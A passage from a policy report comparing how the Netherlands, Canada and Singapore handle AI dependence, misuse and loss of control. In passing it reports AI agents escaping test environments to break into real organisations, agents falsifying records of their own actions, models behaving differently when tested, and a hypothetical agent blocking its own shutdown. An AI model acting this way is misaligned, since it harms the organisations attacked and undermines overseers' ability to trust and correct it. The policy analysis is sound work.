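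Under this division of labour, a hospital or grid operator can arrange a second supplier, but it cannot tell whether hundreds of other organisations have chosen the same one. Somebody in government would need that overview, and the public cannot see whether anyone has it. When asked to study a scenario in which foreign access suddenly ended, Aerdts replied that the cabinet does not discuss its analyses of strategic dependencies in public. It could inform parliament confidentially.

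### What the government pays for

The budget is more modest than the strategies. In March 2026, the cabinet told parliament that the current budget had no room for the financial commitment needed to join a European tender for computing capacity. The tender gave access to a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. In their summer questions, members asked Aerdts to reconsider in light of the Fable outage. She held to the cabinet's view that the market should finance such centres in full, while the government improves conditions for investors.

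Those conditions are hard to meet in the Netherlands, where the electricity grid is congested and land is scarce. Aerdts promised a national approach to data centres for the autumn. The Netherlands already takes part in a smaller European computing project, the AI factory in Groningen. France and Germany are also working with the European Commission on a public-private body to develop frontier AI, and the Netherlands has expressed conditional interest in it.

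IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) reports that the November plans fund infrastructure, safety and support for small and medium-sized businesses, and aim to reduce dependence on large technology companies. Three days before the vision appeared, the finance ministers had proposed an additional AI budget to meet Volt's wishes. It was part of a tax plan that did not yet have secure support, and Dagblad010's *Kabinet wil tientallen miljoenen voor politie en AI-plannen* (2026) reported that nobody had made clear how the government would spend the money.

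| Measure | Government's commitment | Risk it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL, a Dutch language model | €13.5 million, from November 2023 | Supply chain |
| European AI gigafactories | No public money | Supply chain |
| Franco-German frontier AI project | Conditional interest | Supply chain |
| Dutch institute in the ELLIS network of AI research centres | No money reserved as of August 2026 | Supply chain, through skills |
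| Independent AI safety institute | Under study in August 2026; prime minister in favour in September | Misuse and loss of control |
| Plans of November 2026 | €120 million for infrastructure, safety and smaller businesses | Supply chain, with a safety component |
| Extra AI budget proposed in the tax plan | €3 million in 2027, rising to €10 million from 2030 | Not specified |

Most of the entries concern supply, which supports the view that dependence is the cabinet's chief worry. The list also shows how little the cabinet has been willing to spend on reducing that dependence. If the European fund were divided equally, each gigafactory would receive €4 billion. The €120 million, which has to cover several purposes, is 3 per cent of that.

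The safety institute matters most for loss of control. Members asked Aerdts what she thought of the Netherlands, unlike Britain and the United States, having no body able to test the models its economy relied on. She replied that several ministries were studying an independent institute along British lines and expected an advisory report in September. The cabinet would then decide whether to create one, what powers to give it and how it would fit with existing bodies. On 17 September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten backed the idea, as Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reported.

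Even with an institute, the Netherlands would have to negotiate with developers for the kind of access to unfiltered models that Britain had in July, or depend on results from partners.

### Parliament's challenge

Members of parliament had raised the longer-term danger before the summer's incidents. In June, a House committee asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop AI development or regulate it further. Aerdts (2026) replied on 16 June that AI was gradually getting better at more and more tasks.

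The questions became more specific after OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute published their accounts of models acting against real systems. On 19 August, El Boujdaini of D66, the prime minister's own party, and Zwinkels of the Christian Democrats asked what models that break into organisations from a test environment meant for national security and digital infrastructure. They also asked whether the government would argue in Europe for a duty to report such escapes to a regulator and to the organisations affected, similar to the existing duty for data leaks. Another question was about security requirements for the test environments of AI companies that operate or process data in the Netherlands.

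A reporting duty would make middle powers less dependent on what testers choose to publish. It would be of little use unless it bound developers in the United States, which is why the two members looked to the EU.

On 14 September, Aerdts (2026) explained in *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels* that the government needed more time than usual to respond because the subject was very recent and the organisations concerned had to analyse it further. She answered on 5 October in *Antwoord op vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels* (2026).

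On 10 September, Stoffer, of the orthodox Protestant party SGP, asked about news reports that a departing Anthropic researcher had accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and that another employee saw a chance that AI would exterminate humanity. The 2024 assessment had said that this would certainly not happen. An employee's warning does not refute that claim, but it makes the certainty harder to defend because these people work with the models. Aerdts postponed this reply as well, because ministries had to coordinate it (*Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*, 2026). She answered on 26 October, also on behalf of the justice and security minister (*Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*, 2026).

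Dassen raised the future of AI on the first day of September's general political debate, the main annual debate on the government's plans. EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026) reports that others dismissed his concerns. The following week, news emerged that OpenAI models had tried to break into American government websites without instructions from their developers. Dassen told EenVandaag that the subject belonged at the top of the political agenda and that he still saw too little urgency in the cabinet. He had asked in June about the economic cost of losing AI models, and he now wanted the government to step in because of how such models behaved.

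### Whether the law covers AI without a hostile actor

The most detailed challenge came from Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, who sent questions to five members of the government on 25 September. He quoted the judgement in section 3.2 and asked whether the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face gave them reason to revise it. He also asked whether malicious people and states were still an adequate starting point when an agent with a legitimate research or test assignment chose harmful methods that its developer had not intended.

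His legal argument concerned a draft law on the intelligence services that was then open for public consultation. The draft tasks the AIVD with investigating organisations and people whose aims or activities raise a serious suspicion that they endanger the democratic order, national security or other important state interests. Nicolaï asked who or what the AIVD would investigate if an AI system caused the danger without anyone intending it. It might be the company, its directors, its engineers or the computers running the system.

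The government could reply that the words "or activities" already cover a company whose work is dangerous, whatever its intentions. That reading is fairly natural, and Nicolaï anticipated it by asking what legal significance the company's lack of harmful intent would have.

Nicolaï found a clearer gap in the tasks of the MIVD, the military intelligence service. One provision lets it carry out research needed to prevent activities whose purpose is to harm the security or readiness of the armed forces. An AI agent that entered a military network while trying to get a high test score would have no such purpose, and perhaps nobody else would either. The draft also allows an urgent investigation into an unforeseen or immediate threat. Nicolaï asked whether the services could use that power if an AI system unexpectedly began to attack Dutch infrastructure, or whether the case would still have to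 fit one of their ordinary tasks.

Nicolaï quoted the drafters' explanatory memorandum, which acknowledges that technology increasingly shapes national security and that the services have traditionally focused their investigations on people and organisations. He asked why the drafters had nevertheless kept a definition built around those actors.

### Whether the 2024 judgement still stands

It is unclear whether the services have revised their view. The government's answers of 31 August suggest that its public account of the threat had changed little by then. Asked about models that can both find and exploit software flaws, Aerdts described advanced AI's role in the current threat picture as a tool for both attackers and defenders. She did not mention the models that had attacked real organisations without anyone's instruction, although those incidents had been disclosed weeks earlier. The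 question was about dual use, which may explain the narrow answer, but it also gave her an opportunity to mention them.

Jetten's support for a safety institute and the November funding for safety point to growing concern, but they do not show that the government has revised its estimate of the probability of loss of control. A government might want a testing body only to learn how much a model could help a hacker.

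The events of July contradict the 2024 judgement's broader premise that the danger lies in the intentions of whoever uses the technology, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI intending it. They do not disprove the judgement's statement that no system could survive and copy itself independently, since the agents stopped when people intervened.

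## Canada: reducing reliance on American technology

Canada's government shares the Dutch worry about dependence on American suppliers and has put far more public money into reducing that dependence. In October 2026, it committed up to C$1.6 billion to a stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that trains language models for businesses and governments. The government's AI strategy discusses dependence and misuse but doesn't mention loss of control, even though Canadian scientists are among the best-known people warning about it. In 2025, however, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, helped run a workshop whose scenarios included AI that nobody can control.

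### From one AI law to three tracks

The government first tried to regulate AI through a single law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which it introduced in 2022. The bill would have placed obligations on "high-impact" AI systems but left later regulations to define them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, published in November 2026, recounts that ChatGPT appeared a few months after the bill, and that in late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. It also reports that critics found the bill vague and complained that its drafters had not consulted the public enough. The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

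David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations and a former justice minister, told the Council that the bill had been "edging more towards the European model". Canada's present approach is to build AI capacity at home, legislate against specific harms and join coalitions on single issues.

The failed bill is a good argument for the change. A single law on a general-purpose technology must either leave its main terms open, as this bill did, or define them and risk that the technology soon outgrows them. Narrower laws are easier to draft. The government now plans laws on privacy, children's online safety, chatbots and deepfakes, according to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), better known as AI for All. These would mainly protect people who use AI or whose data and likeness are exploited using it. The strategy does not propose requiring developers to test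 their most capable models before release, so Canada is making little use of market rules to influence how developers build them.

### The argument for building at home

Prime Minister Mark Carney explained the reasoning behind the first track at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He argued that great powers were using economic integration as a weapon. He said middle powers should therefore strengthen themselves and cooperate, so that nobody could force them to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, and the biggest are American.

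AI for All applied this argument to AI on 4 June. Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms, companies store sensitive data in foreign jurisdictions, and the government relies on infrastructure that Canada does not own. The strategy warns that reliance on foreign models can give others leverage, especially in government and defence. The government wants infrastructure that runs under Canadian law and control, so that no other state can cut it off. Eight days later, the American export order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

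The government also makes an economic argument. Canadian researchers did much of the work that made modern AI possible, but American companies bought many of the resulting ventures and hired the people. In September, AI minister Evan Solomon argued that a country without its own AI would have to rent it from its neighbours (Reynolds, 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says*). Lametti said that Canada does not want to rely on hyperscalers "south of the border".

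Under an approach the government calls "build-partner-buy", Canada makes the most important things itself where it can and otherwise works with trusted allies or buys what is on the market, so these measures do not amount to a plan for self-sufficiency.

### What the government is buying

Carney announced the Cohere investment in Montreal on 29 October. His office's news release, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), describes it as a commercial investment alongside private backers, including the chip designer Nvidia, the Canadian telecoms company Bell and the German retail group Schwarz. The government will pay in stages and check Cohere's progress against its promises. By 2030, the company must create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada. It must also keep its headquarters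 in the country.

Cohere also promised to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Unlike the promises on jobs and computing, this one has no amount or deadline, and the announcement does not make any payment depend on a safety test.

Most of the remaining money goes to computing. In April, the Government of Canada opened a competition to design, build and run a Canadian-owned supercomputer, as announced in *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). The government's briefing note for ministers, *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage*, gives the budgets for the supercomputer and two smaller computing programmes. The other sums in the table come from AI for All and the Cohere announcement.

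| Commitment | Amount (C$) | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in Cohere | Up to 1.6 billion | More advanced models, computing capacity and staff |
| Public supercomputer | 705 million | A Canadian-owned machine for researchers and industry |
| Expansion of the Compute Access Fund | 700 million | Affordable Canadian computing for smaller companies |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | 500 million | Capital for promising AI companies, sometimes in return for shares |
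| Near-term computing projects | 200 million | Extra capacity at research institutes and for health data |
| Secure computing facility | 95 million | A facility led by two federal bodies |
| Expansion of the AI Safety Institute | 50 million | Tracking risks, research and evaluations of models |

The other six items together receive C$76 for every dollar that the safety institute receives. This ratio exaggerates how much more the government cares about those items, because testing a model costs much less than building a data centre and the Cohere shares may earn a return. But the strategy gives the safety institute C$50 million, the same amount it gives a programme that helps artists and other creators use AI.

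Even these amounts leave Canada heavily dependent on foreign companies. The strategy cites an estimate that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. The government's planned partnerships with private investors would supply 0.85 gigawatts by then, about 15 per cent of that need, and might later grow to 2.3 gigawatts. The government expects hyperscalers to provide much of the rest. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Meta alone has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, compared with the roughly C$2 billion that Ottawa had earlier set aside for computing.

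The business writer Don Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, argues that a foreign company or government could still shut off a data centre in Canada if the software or the legal authority over it stayed abroad. Cohere reduces that risk by letting customers run its models in their own secure systems. Canada would still depend on foreign factories, which make almost all of the processors that train AI models. Nvidia, which is investing in Cohere alongside the government, is the leading designer of those processors and is subject to American export controls.

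The strategy calls Cohere one of a handful of frontier model companies in the world. But Cohere falls below the frontier by the compute test that Schwab and colleagues used, and the October announcement implies something similar by saying the money will let Cohere develop "far more advanced models". If Washington cut off the leading American models again, Cohere could keep many ordinary services running, but Canadian cyber defenders who needed the best model would probably still notice the loss.

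### Where the AI strategy places each risk

Two of the strategy's six chapters, on infrastructure and on Canadian companies, are mostly about dependence, and a third, on alliances, opens with it. Misuse is covered mainly in the chapter on protecting Canadians, where the government lists deepfakes used as sexual violence, disinformation during elections, foreign interference, fraud and extortion. The government also promises to work with frontier developers to protect critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". That phrase could include an AI system acting without human direction, but the surrounding text is about cybersecurity and does not mention the possibility.

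The strategy comes closest to discussing the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI in its profile of LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, is the most prominent of the Canadian scientists who warn of this risk. LawZero is developing systems meant to oversee the AI agents that frontier companies deploy. According to the profile, this work puts Canada at the centre of efforts to keep increasingly capable AI "aligned with human interests".

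The profile appears in the chapter on helping Canadian companies grow, where the government describes safe-by-design AI as a strategic asset that could become a world-leading solution if "scaled commercially". The government promises to support research on Canadian models with safety at their core but does not say how much it will spend. It therefore treats the work prompted by Bengio's concern as a strength to build on and perhaps export, but the chapter on protecting Canadians does not list the danger that LawZero was set up to address.

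According to the strategy, half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The government presents this as evidence of low trust, and it wants to increase trust so that more people will use AI. It does not discuss whether the fear might be justified.

This restraint is arguably reasonable, since AI for All is mainly an economic plan and came before the July incidents, in which models under test attacked real organisations. The safety institute could also use its new money to pay for tests of whether models resist correction, since its stated tasks cover emerging risks of any kind. But the strategy promises to protect national security, and outside analysts have criticised it on that ground. Marijan, in *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, argues that the strategy recognises foreign dependence but largely overlooks the international security dynamics that will affect its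 success. *AI for All, Security for Whom* adds that the strategy scatters security tasks across its chapters instead of organising them in one place.

The government also promotes open-source AI because organisations can inspect and adapt the models and depend less on any one supplier. The strategy's section on open-source AI does not mention that attackers can use the same models.

### Frontier AI in the national security strategy

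On the day of the Cohere announcement, Carney launched Canada's first national security strategy in more than twenty years. Xinhua's *Canada unveils first national security strategy in over 20 years* (2026) lists the strategy's five priorities: economic security, foreign policy, the armed forces, public safety, and intelligence. The government will update the strategy at least every four years.

The Government of Canada's *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026) deliberately begins with economic security. Carney writes in its foreword that Canada's deep integration with other countries, once a strength, has become a vulnerability. The plan also seeks a "cooperative, clear-eyed relationship with the United States". It names eight groups of strategic capabilities that Canada must build or secure with partners. The first group, emerging technologies, includes cloud and AI computing, so supply-chain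 risk is clearly part of security policy.

The plan also lists "frontier AI" among the challenges that Canada must withstand, alongside great-power rivalry, authoritarian aggression, climate change and pandemics. Rivalry and aggression involve hostile states, but climate change and most pandemics do not, so the list does not show whether the government means an attacker's use of frontier AI or the behaviour of the AI itself. The remedies in the same sentence are reliable intelligence, satellite communications, secure telecommunications and data storage. These would help against a cut-off or a hacker and might help Canada detect an AI system that had escaped control, but they would not make any model easier to control.

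In *Canada’s National Security Framework Will Live or Die*, da Mota (2026) writes that five more detailed policies will follow the framework, one for each priority. Those on public safety and intelligence could settle whether Canadian agencies should watch for AI systems that act without human direction. Da Mota's main complaint is that the government treats cloud and AI computing as strategic but never defines what sovereignty over them means in practice. He would not count a company as Canadian if a foreign parent held a majority stake.

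### Scenarios with security officials

Da Mota had earlier worked on a study that dealt directly with loss of control. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, brought about 30 people together in Ottawa for a day, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in 2026 in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

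Until then, public warnings from Canada's security agencies had emphasised misuse. The report cites a 2024 publication on how existing AI helps cybercriminals and state-sponsored hackers, issued by the Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency that includes the national Cyber Centre. The workshop looked at what more capable systems might do by 2030. Its organisers built five scenarios by varying how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. Some of the scenarios involve superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities.

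| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as today and easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced and mostly controllable | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Several controllable superintelligences | War between AI powers | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
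| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make it serve humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | An existential threat to humanity | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building them |

The report's separate list of six dangers adds the economic and military decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. AI for All addresses this danger more fully than the others, with a target of raising business use of AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. The fourth column also shows that the response to superintelligence depends on whether people can control it. If they can, the political question is who directs it, but the only remedy offered for a superintelligence beyond human control is not to build it.

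The recommendations go well beyond current Canadian policy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to start preparing for the possibility that someone develops human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. They recommend that no one build such systems until the global risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process that draws on scientists and the public. They also propose arms-control agreements among the leading AI powers and checks that stop one leader or company from seizing control of an AI system. If the United States and China will not cooperate yet, they want other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that the two could join later. Canada could do this without hosting a frontier developer.

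The Ottawa workshop shows that officials in the office that later published the security strategy had considered loss of control before they helped put "frontier AI" on the strategy's list. The report is not evidence that the Canadian government considers loss of control likely. Scenario exercises explore what would follow if an event occurred, regardless of its probability, and the organisers picked these scenarios partly because governments had neglected them. The text does not necessarily reflect the participants' views either. Starting from uncertainty about control made the workshop more likely to produce a scenario in which control fails, just as starting from known adversaries made the Dutch services more likely to conclude that AI strengthens those adversaries.

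### Alliances and a Middle Power Charter

The third track, coalitions, relies mainly on Europe and other middle powers. In February 2026, Canada and Germany founded the Sovereign Technology Alliance. They plan to share AI models, infrastructure and research, and to agree on common standards for evaluating AI, which could help them test foreign models. AI for All reports eleven recent partnerships that cover AI, including work with Britain on safety and with Australia's AI safety institute. Other partnerships bring in money. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is investing in Canadian data infrastructure, so part of what Canada calls sovereign capacity may have foreign owners too.

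Before the Canada–EU summit in Montreal in autumn 2026, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to draft a Middle Power Charter. Their model was the Atlantic Charter of 1941, in which Roosevelt and Churchill set out principles for the post-war order. The new charter would commit its members to defend their independence and to cooperate on the technologies they need for security and prosperity.

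Tapscott supports the idea and wants AI at its centre. He proposes an alliance in which each country keeps enough computing power, models and skilled people to run its essential services on its own, and shares the rest under common technical standards. A hospital or bank could then switch between trusted suppliers without rebuilding its systems, and a member could keep operating if an ally left. This would reduce supply-chain risk more cheaply than eleven or twelve separate national programmes.

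Tapscott's proposals on safety are more ambitious than Ottawa's. Members would license and independently inspect the most powerful systems, require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and serious failures, and insist on a means of stopping AI agents. Tapscott notes that lawmakers began to discuss "kill switches" after AI agents escaped from a test, and adds that an American company could suspend service to Canada during a dispute. A switch that lets a developer stop a dangerous agent also lets the developer, or its government, cut off a customer. Canada would want someone to be able to stop a dangerous agent, but would also want a say in when they use that power.

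### Whether private firms already hold the power

Carney told middle powers in Davos that they must be at the table or end up on the menu. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects that private companies are already at the table and that he wrongly assumes states are still the main actors in great-power competition. AI companies now supply abilities that once belonged to national agencies, and they counter some threats. Anthropic, for example, reported disrupting an Iranian plot to use its Claude model to target American warships. Governments depend on what such companies choose to detect and disclose.

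Newman also places Amazon's market value between the annual output of Canada and Brazil. This comparison is weaker evidence because market value is an estimate of everything a company will ever earn, while output is what a country produces in one year, and because a company cannot pass laws or issue export orders.

The June order is the best evidence against Newman's argument, because it showed that a state can still overrule one of these firms. Newman partly allows for this when she writes that states have not become bystanders. The order is less reassuring for Canada, because it was the United States that overruled Anthropic.

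Tapscott accepts that middle powers cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop. He argues that these countries can still set rules for their own companies and institutions, and use their combined economic and diplomatic influence to seek wider agreements. Canada could begin with Cohere, because the government is paying for its shares in the company in stages and could make later payments conditional on safety tests. That would set an example for other governments, but it would not change how American companies train the models that most worry Bengio.

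## Singapore: adopting AI and convening research on its safety

Canada is paying to keep an AI company of its own, but Singapore's government believes it cannot outspend the countries that lead in AI. It encourages businesses and public agencies to use foreign AI, invites foreign AI companies to set up in Singapore, and hosts scientists who study AI safety. In 2025, American and Chinese researchers met there and agreed on a research agenda that covers loss of control over AI. The government's cybersecurity advice deals mainly with attackers who use AI, but in September 2026 the foreign minister listed three risks from AI at the United Nations, with loss of control first.

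### A plan for using other countries' AI

The national AI strategy is largely about adoption. The Singapore government's *NAIS update* (2026), which revised the strategy in May, concentrates on manufacturing, finance, transport and healthcare, which together produced about 40 per cent of the country's output in 2025. The government also promises to help 10,000 smaller companies over three years. More than 73,000 public officers already use a government AI assistant every month.

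Companies from the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, take part in Singapore's AI efforts. Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research Asia have bases in Singapore, and OpenAI helped build a chatbot that directs citizens to public services. The research programme AI Singapore worked with Google, Nvidia and China's Alibaba to develop SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages.

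Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, also oversees cybersecurity. Teo (2026) argued in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that a country with few resources has the most to lose by disregarding AI. Singapore can't compete on money, so it hopes to attract companies and researchers as a place where people trust the technology. Banks and hospitals will use AI for important work only if they have reason to think it is reliable. This gives the government a commercial reason to support safety research, even if it considers the worst outcomes unlikely.

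Teo named over-dependence as one of four main concerns. She warned that when a foreign system fails, officials may not be able to see how it works or how anyone decided who could use it. Less than four weeks later, the American export order put customers everywhere in that position. Foreign laboratories bring Singapore jobs and skills, but they would offer little protection against another order that covers foreign nationals wherever they are.

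### How scientists agreed on the Singapore Consensus

In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. The next summit was a year away, and Euronews (2025) reported that Singapore's government held its own meeting rather than wait. On 26 April, more than 100 people from 11 countries gathered to decide what AI safety researchers should work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the result.

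Eight scientists planned it, five from North American institutions (including Yoshua Bengio), two from Tsinghua University in Beijing and one from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Other contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and people from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who later co-wrote the Ottawa scenario study, also took part. They all contributed as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers.

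The planning committee based its first draft on the *International AI Safety Report* and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It sent the draft to every participant and revised it several times after written comments and in-person discussion, looking for points on which researchers with different views broadly agreed. The participants agreed on which technical questions need work, which is easier than agreeing on how dangerous AI is or what governments should do. They could only record that experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control.

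Song and colleagues divide the research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control after deployment. The imaginary power-grid agent that learned to block its own shutdown shows how these differ:

- Risk assessment would look for tests that reveal the tendency before anyone installs the agent. It would also look for ways to let outside auditors run those tests without exposing the developer's secrets.
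- Development would try to specify the goal of a reliable grid so that the agent gains nothing by ignoring its operators. Researchers would then build a system to that specification and verify that it meets it.
- Control would provide monitoring that catches the agent's resistance and lets people intervene.

The scientists defined loss of control as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition covers both people passively handing over control and a system undermining their oversight in pursuit of its own goals. They considered the AI of 2025 incapable of causing loss of control, but cited cases in which systems had used limited abilities to undermine control, for example to avoid being replaced.

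Four months earlier, the Dutch intelligence services had described nearly the same two routes. The services ranked the danger far below that from human adversaries, while the scientists in Singapore wanted better ways to measure it. These conclusions are compatible, because research on a future threat is most useful if it starts early.

### The second meeting

Singapore repeated the exchange on 18 and 19 May 2026, with people from 13 countries. Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, hosts the updated Consensus, dated July.

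| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese contributors | Mainly universities and research institutes | Also companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei |
| Societal resilience | Part of control | A fourth research area |
| Loss of control | Gives artificial general intelligence as the example | Drops that example and adds two routes: people deliberately release highly autonomous agents, or AI gradually gains economic and political influence |
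| AI agents | No separate report | A companion report with ten principles, such as limiting an agent's access and being able to interrupt it |

The 2026 contributors regard attempts to undermine control as a practical problem for safety testing. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research noticed this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence that the model was aligned. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so their staff may struggle to check whether the supervision works.

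This affects Singapore's plan to accredit private testers, which Teo announced because companies that want their AI tested ask whom they can trust. Accreditation can show that a tester is competent and independent of the developer, but not that a model would behave as well outside the test as it did during it.

Little information about funded research is public. Teo told the May meeting that she was encouraged by offers to fund projects that the Consensus prioritises, but she gave no amounts and named no donors or projects. The safety institute has also published *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026), partly because organisations are giving agents more access to sensitive information. The report covers an exercise in which people try to make AI systems fail.

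### Cybersecurity advice after Mythos

Eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) issued an advisory on frontier models. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026), the agency warned that such models could reportedly cut the time needed to find and exploit a software flaw from months to hours, but it saw no current signs of misuse. Digital Watch's *Singapore advisory warns frontier AI could accelerate cybersecurity risks* lists the agency's recommendations, which include faster patching and dividing networks into separate parts.

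Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, answered questions about Mythos in parliament on 5 May. He said the government had no access to the model and knew of no local bank that did, so officials relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and contacts at the large AI companies (MDDI, 2026). Tan described AI-enabled hacking as "an amplification of an existing systemic risk", which is close to the Dutch services' view.

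He also said the abilities of Mythos were part of a continuum, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable ones. That day, the CSA wrote to the boards of companies that run critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly quotes the CSA's chief executive, David Koh, as warning that frontier AI had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" in a month. The two statements are compatible, because models can improve steadily and still reach a point at which patching software once a month is too slow.

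Tan expected that AI agents would eventually run entire hacking campaigns by themselves, but he discussed them as tools for attackers. On 5 August, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Lee Hui Ying asked in parliament how the government assessed such risks. MDDI (2026) referred Lee to Tan's answer from May, which came eleven weeks before the break-in became public and did not cover what Singapore should ask of a developer whose model attacks somebody without being instructed to.

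### Guidance on AI agents

The government has focused more on how organisations use agents. Teo launched a governance framework for agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) describes its four steps: organisations should assess the risks and limit an agent's powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and train its users. The CSA gave similar advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* reports that the agency recommended giving it only the access it needs and requiring human approval.

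These precautions address part of what the Consensus means by loss of control. If a person has to approve risky actions, an organisation is less likely to hand over important decisions to AI without noticing. Approval is weaker protection against a system that undermines oversight. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and a supervisor who trusted such records could wrongly approve an action. The framework also does not require foreign developers to change how they train their models.

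Members of parliament have asked several times when guidance will become law. In October 2025, Andre Low raised the danger of AI agents behaving in unforeseen ways, and MDDI (2025) replied that existing laws, such as those on data protection, fair employment and broadcasting, covered many AI risks. The following July, according to MDDI (2026), Alex Yeo quoted the national strategy's promise to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective" and asked what the threshold for doing so was. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that by 6 October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. The government knew of no cyberattack on its agencies by an unsupervised AI agent.

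Young (2026), in *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*, quotes Teo's admission in July that the errors and risks of agents "are honestly not completely well understood". This uncertainty is a reason to wait before legislating, because a law written too early could impose the wrong precautions. But it is also a reason to require companies to report incidents soon, so that regulators can learn from the reports what a later law should cover.

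### Ministers on loss of control

In her May speech, Teo attributed the worry about loss of control to experts, but by September ministers were expressing it themselves. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wrote on 22 September that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). A day later, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a health-system database in June. On 25 September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan called loss of control "a very real risk". IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) also quotes him as saying that anyone who claims absolute control of the kill switch "is fooling you".

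Balakrishnan took the subject to the UN General Assembly the next day. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also warned that rogue actors could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and that AI could disrupt politics and the economy. He asked governments to consider a framework convention, a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions. He also wanted an international body for technical standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. That week Singapore had signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding international oversight of frontier models. But Balakrishnan thought it was too late to halt AI development, given the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake.

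Teo's message to Singaporeans on 2 October was more modest. She wrote that agents might misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions. Chee (2026), in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*, gives the example of a shopping agent that a malicious website tricks into making purchases. In that case a person causes the failure, and the owner can switch the agent off.

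Loss of control appears by name in the Consensus and in ministers' speeches to international audiences, but not in Tan's detailed statement to parliament on frontier AI and cybersecurity. This may be partly because Tan was advising organisations that run networks, and they can patch their servers but cannot change how a foreign company trains its models.

### Whether the Consensus has changed anyone's conduct

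Hosting the exchange has brought Singapore attention that its size alone would not. Employees of OpenAI and Huawei contributed to the same document in 2026, while their governments were competing over AI. The scientists support such cooperation because they think some safety research helps everyone and reveals little to competitors. They compare it to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety standards. They also recognise that some work is too sensitive to share, including methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model.

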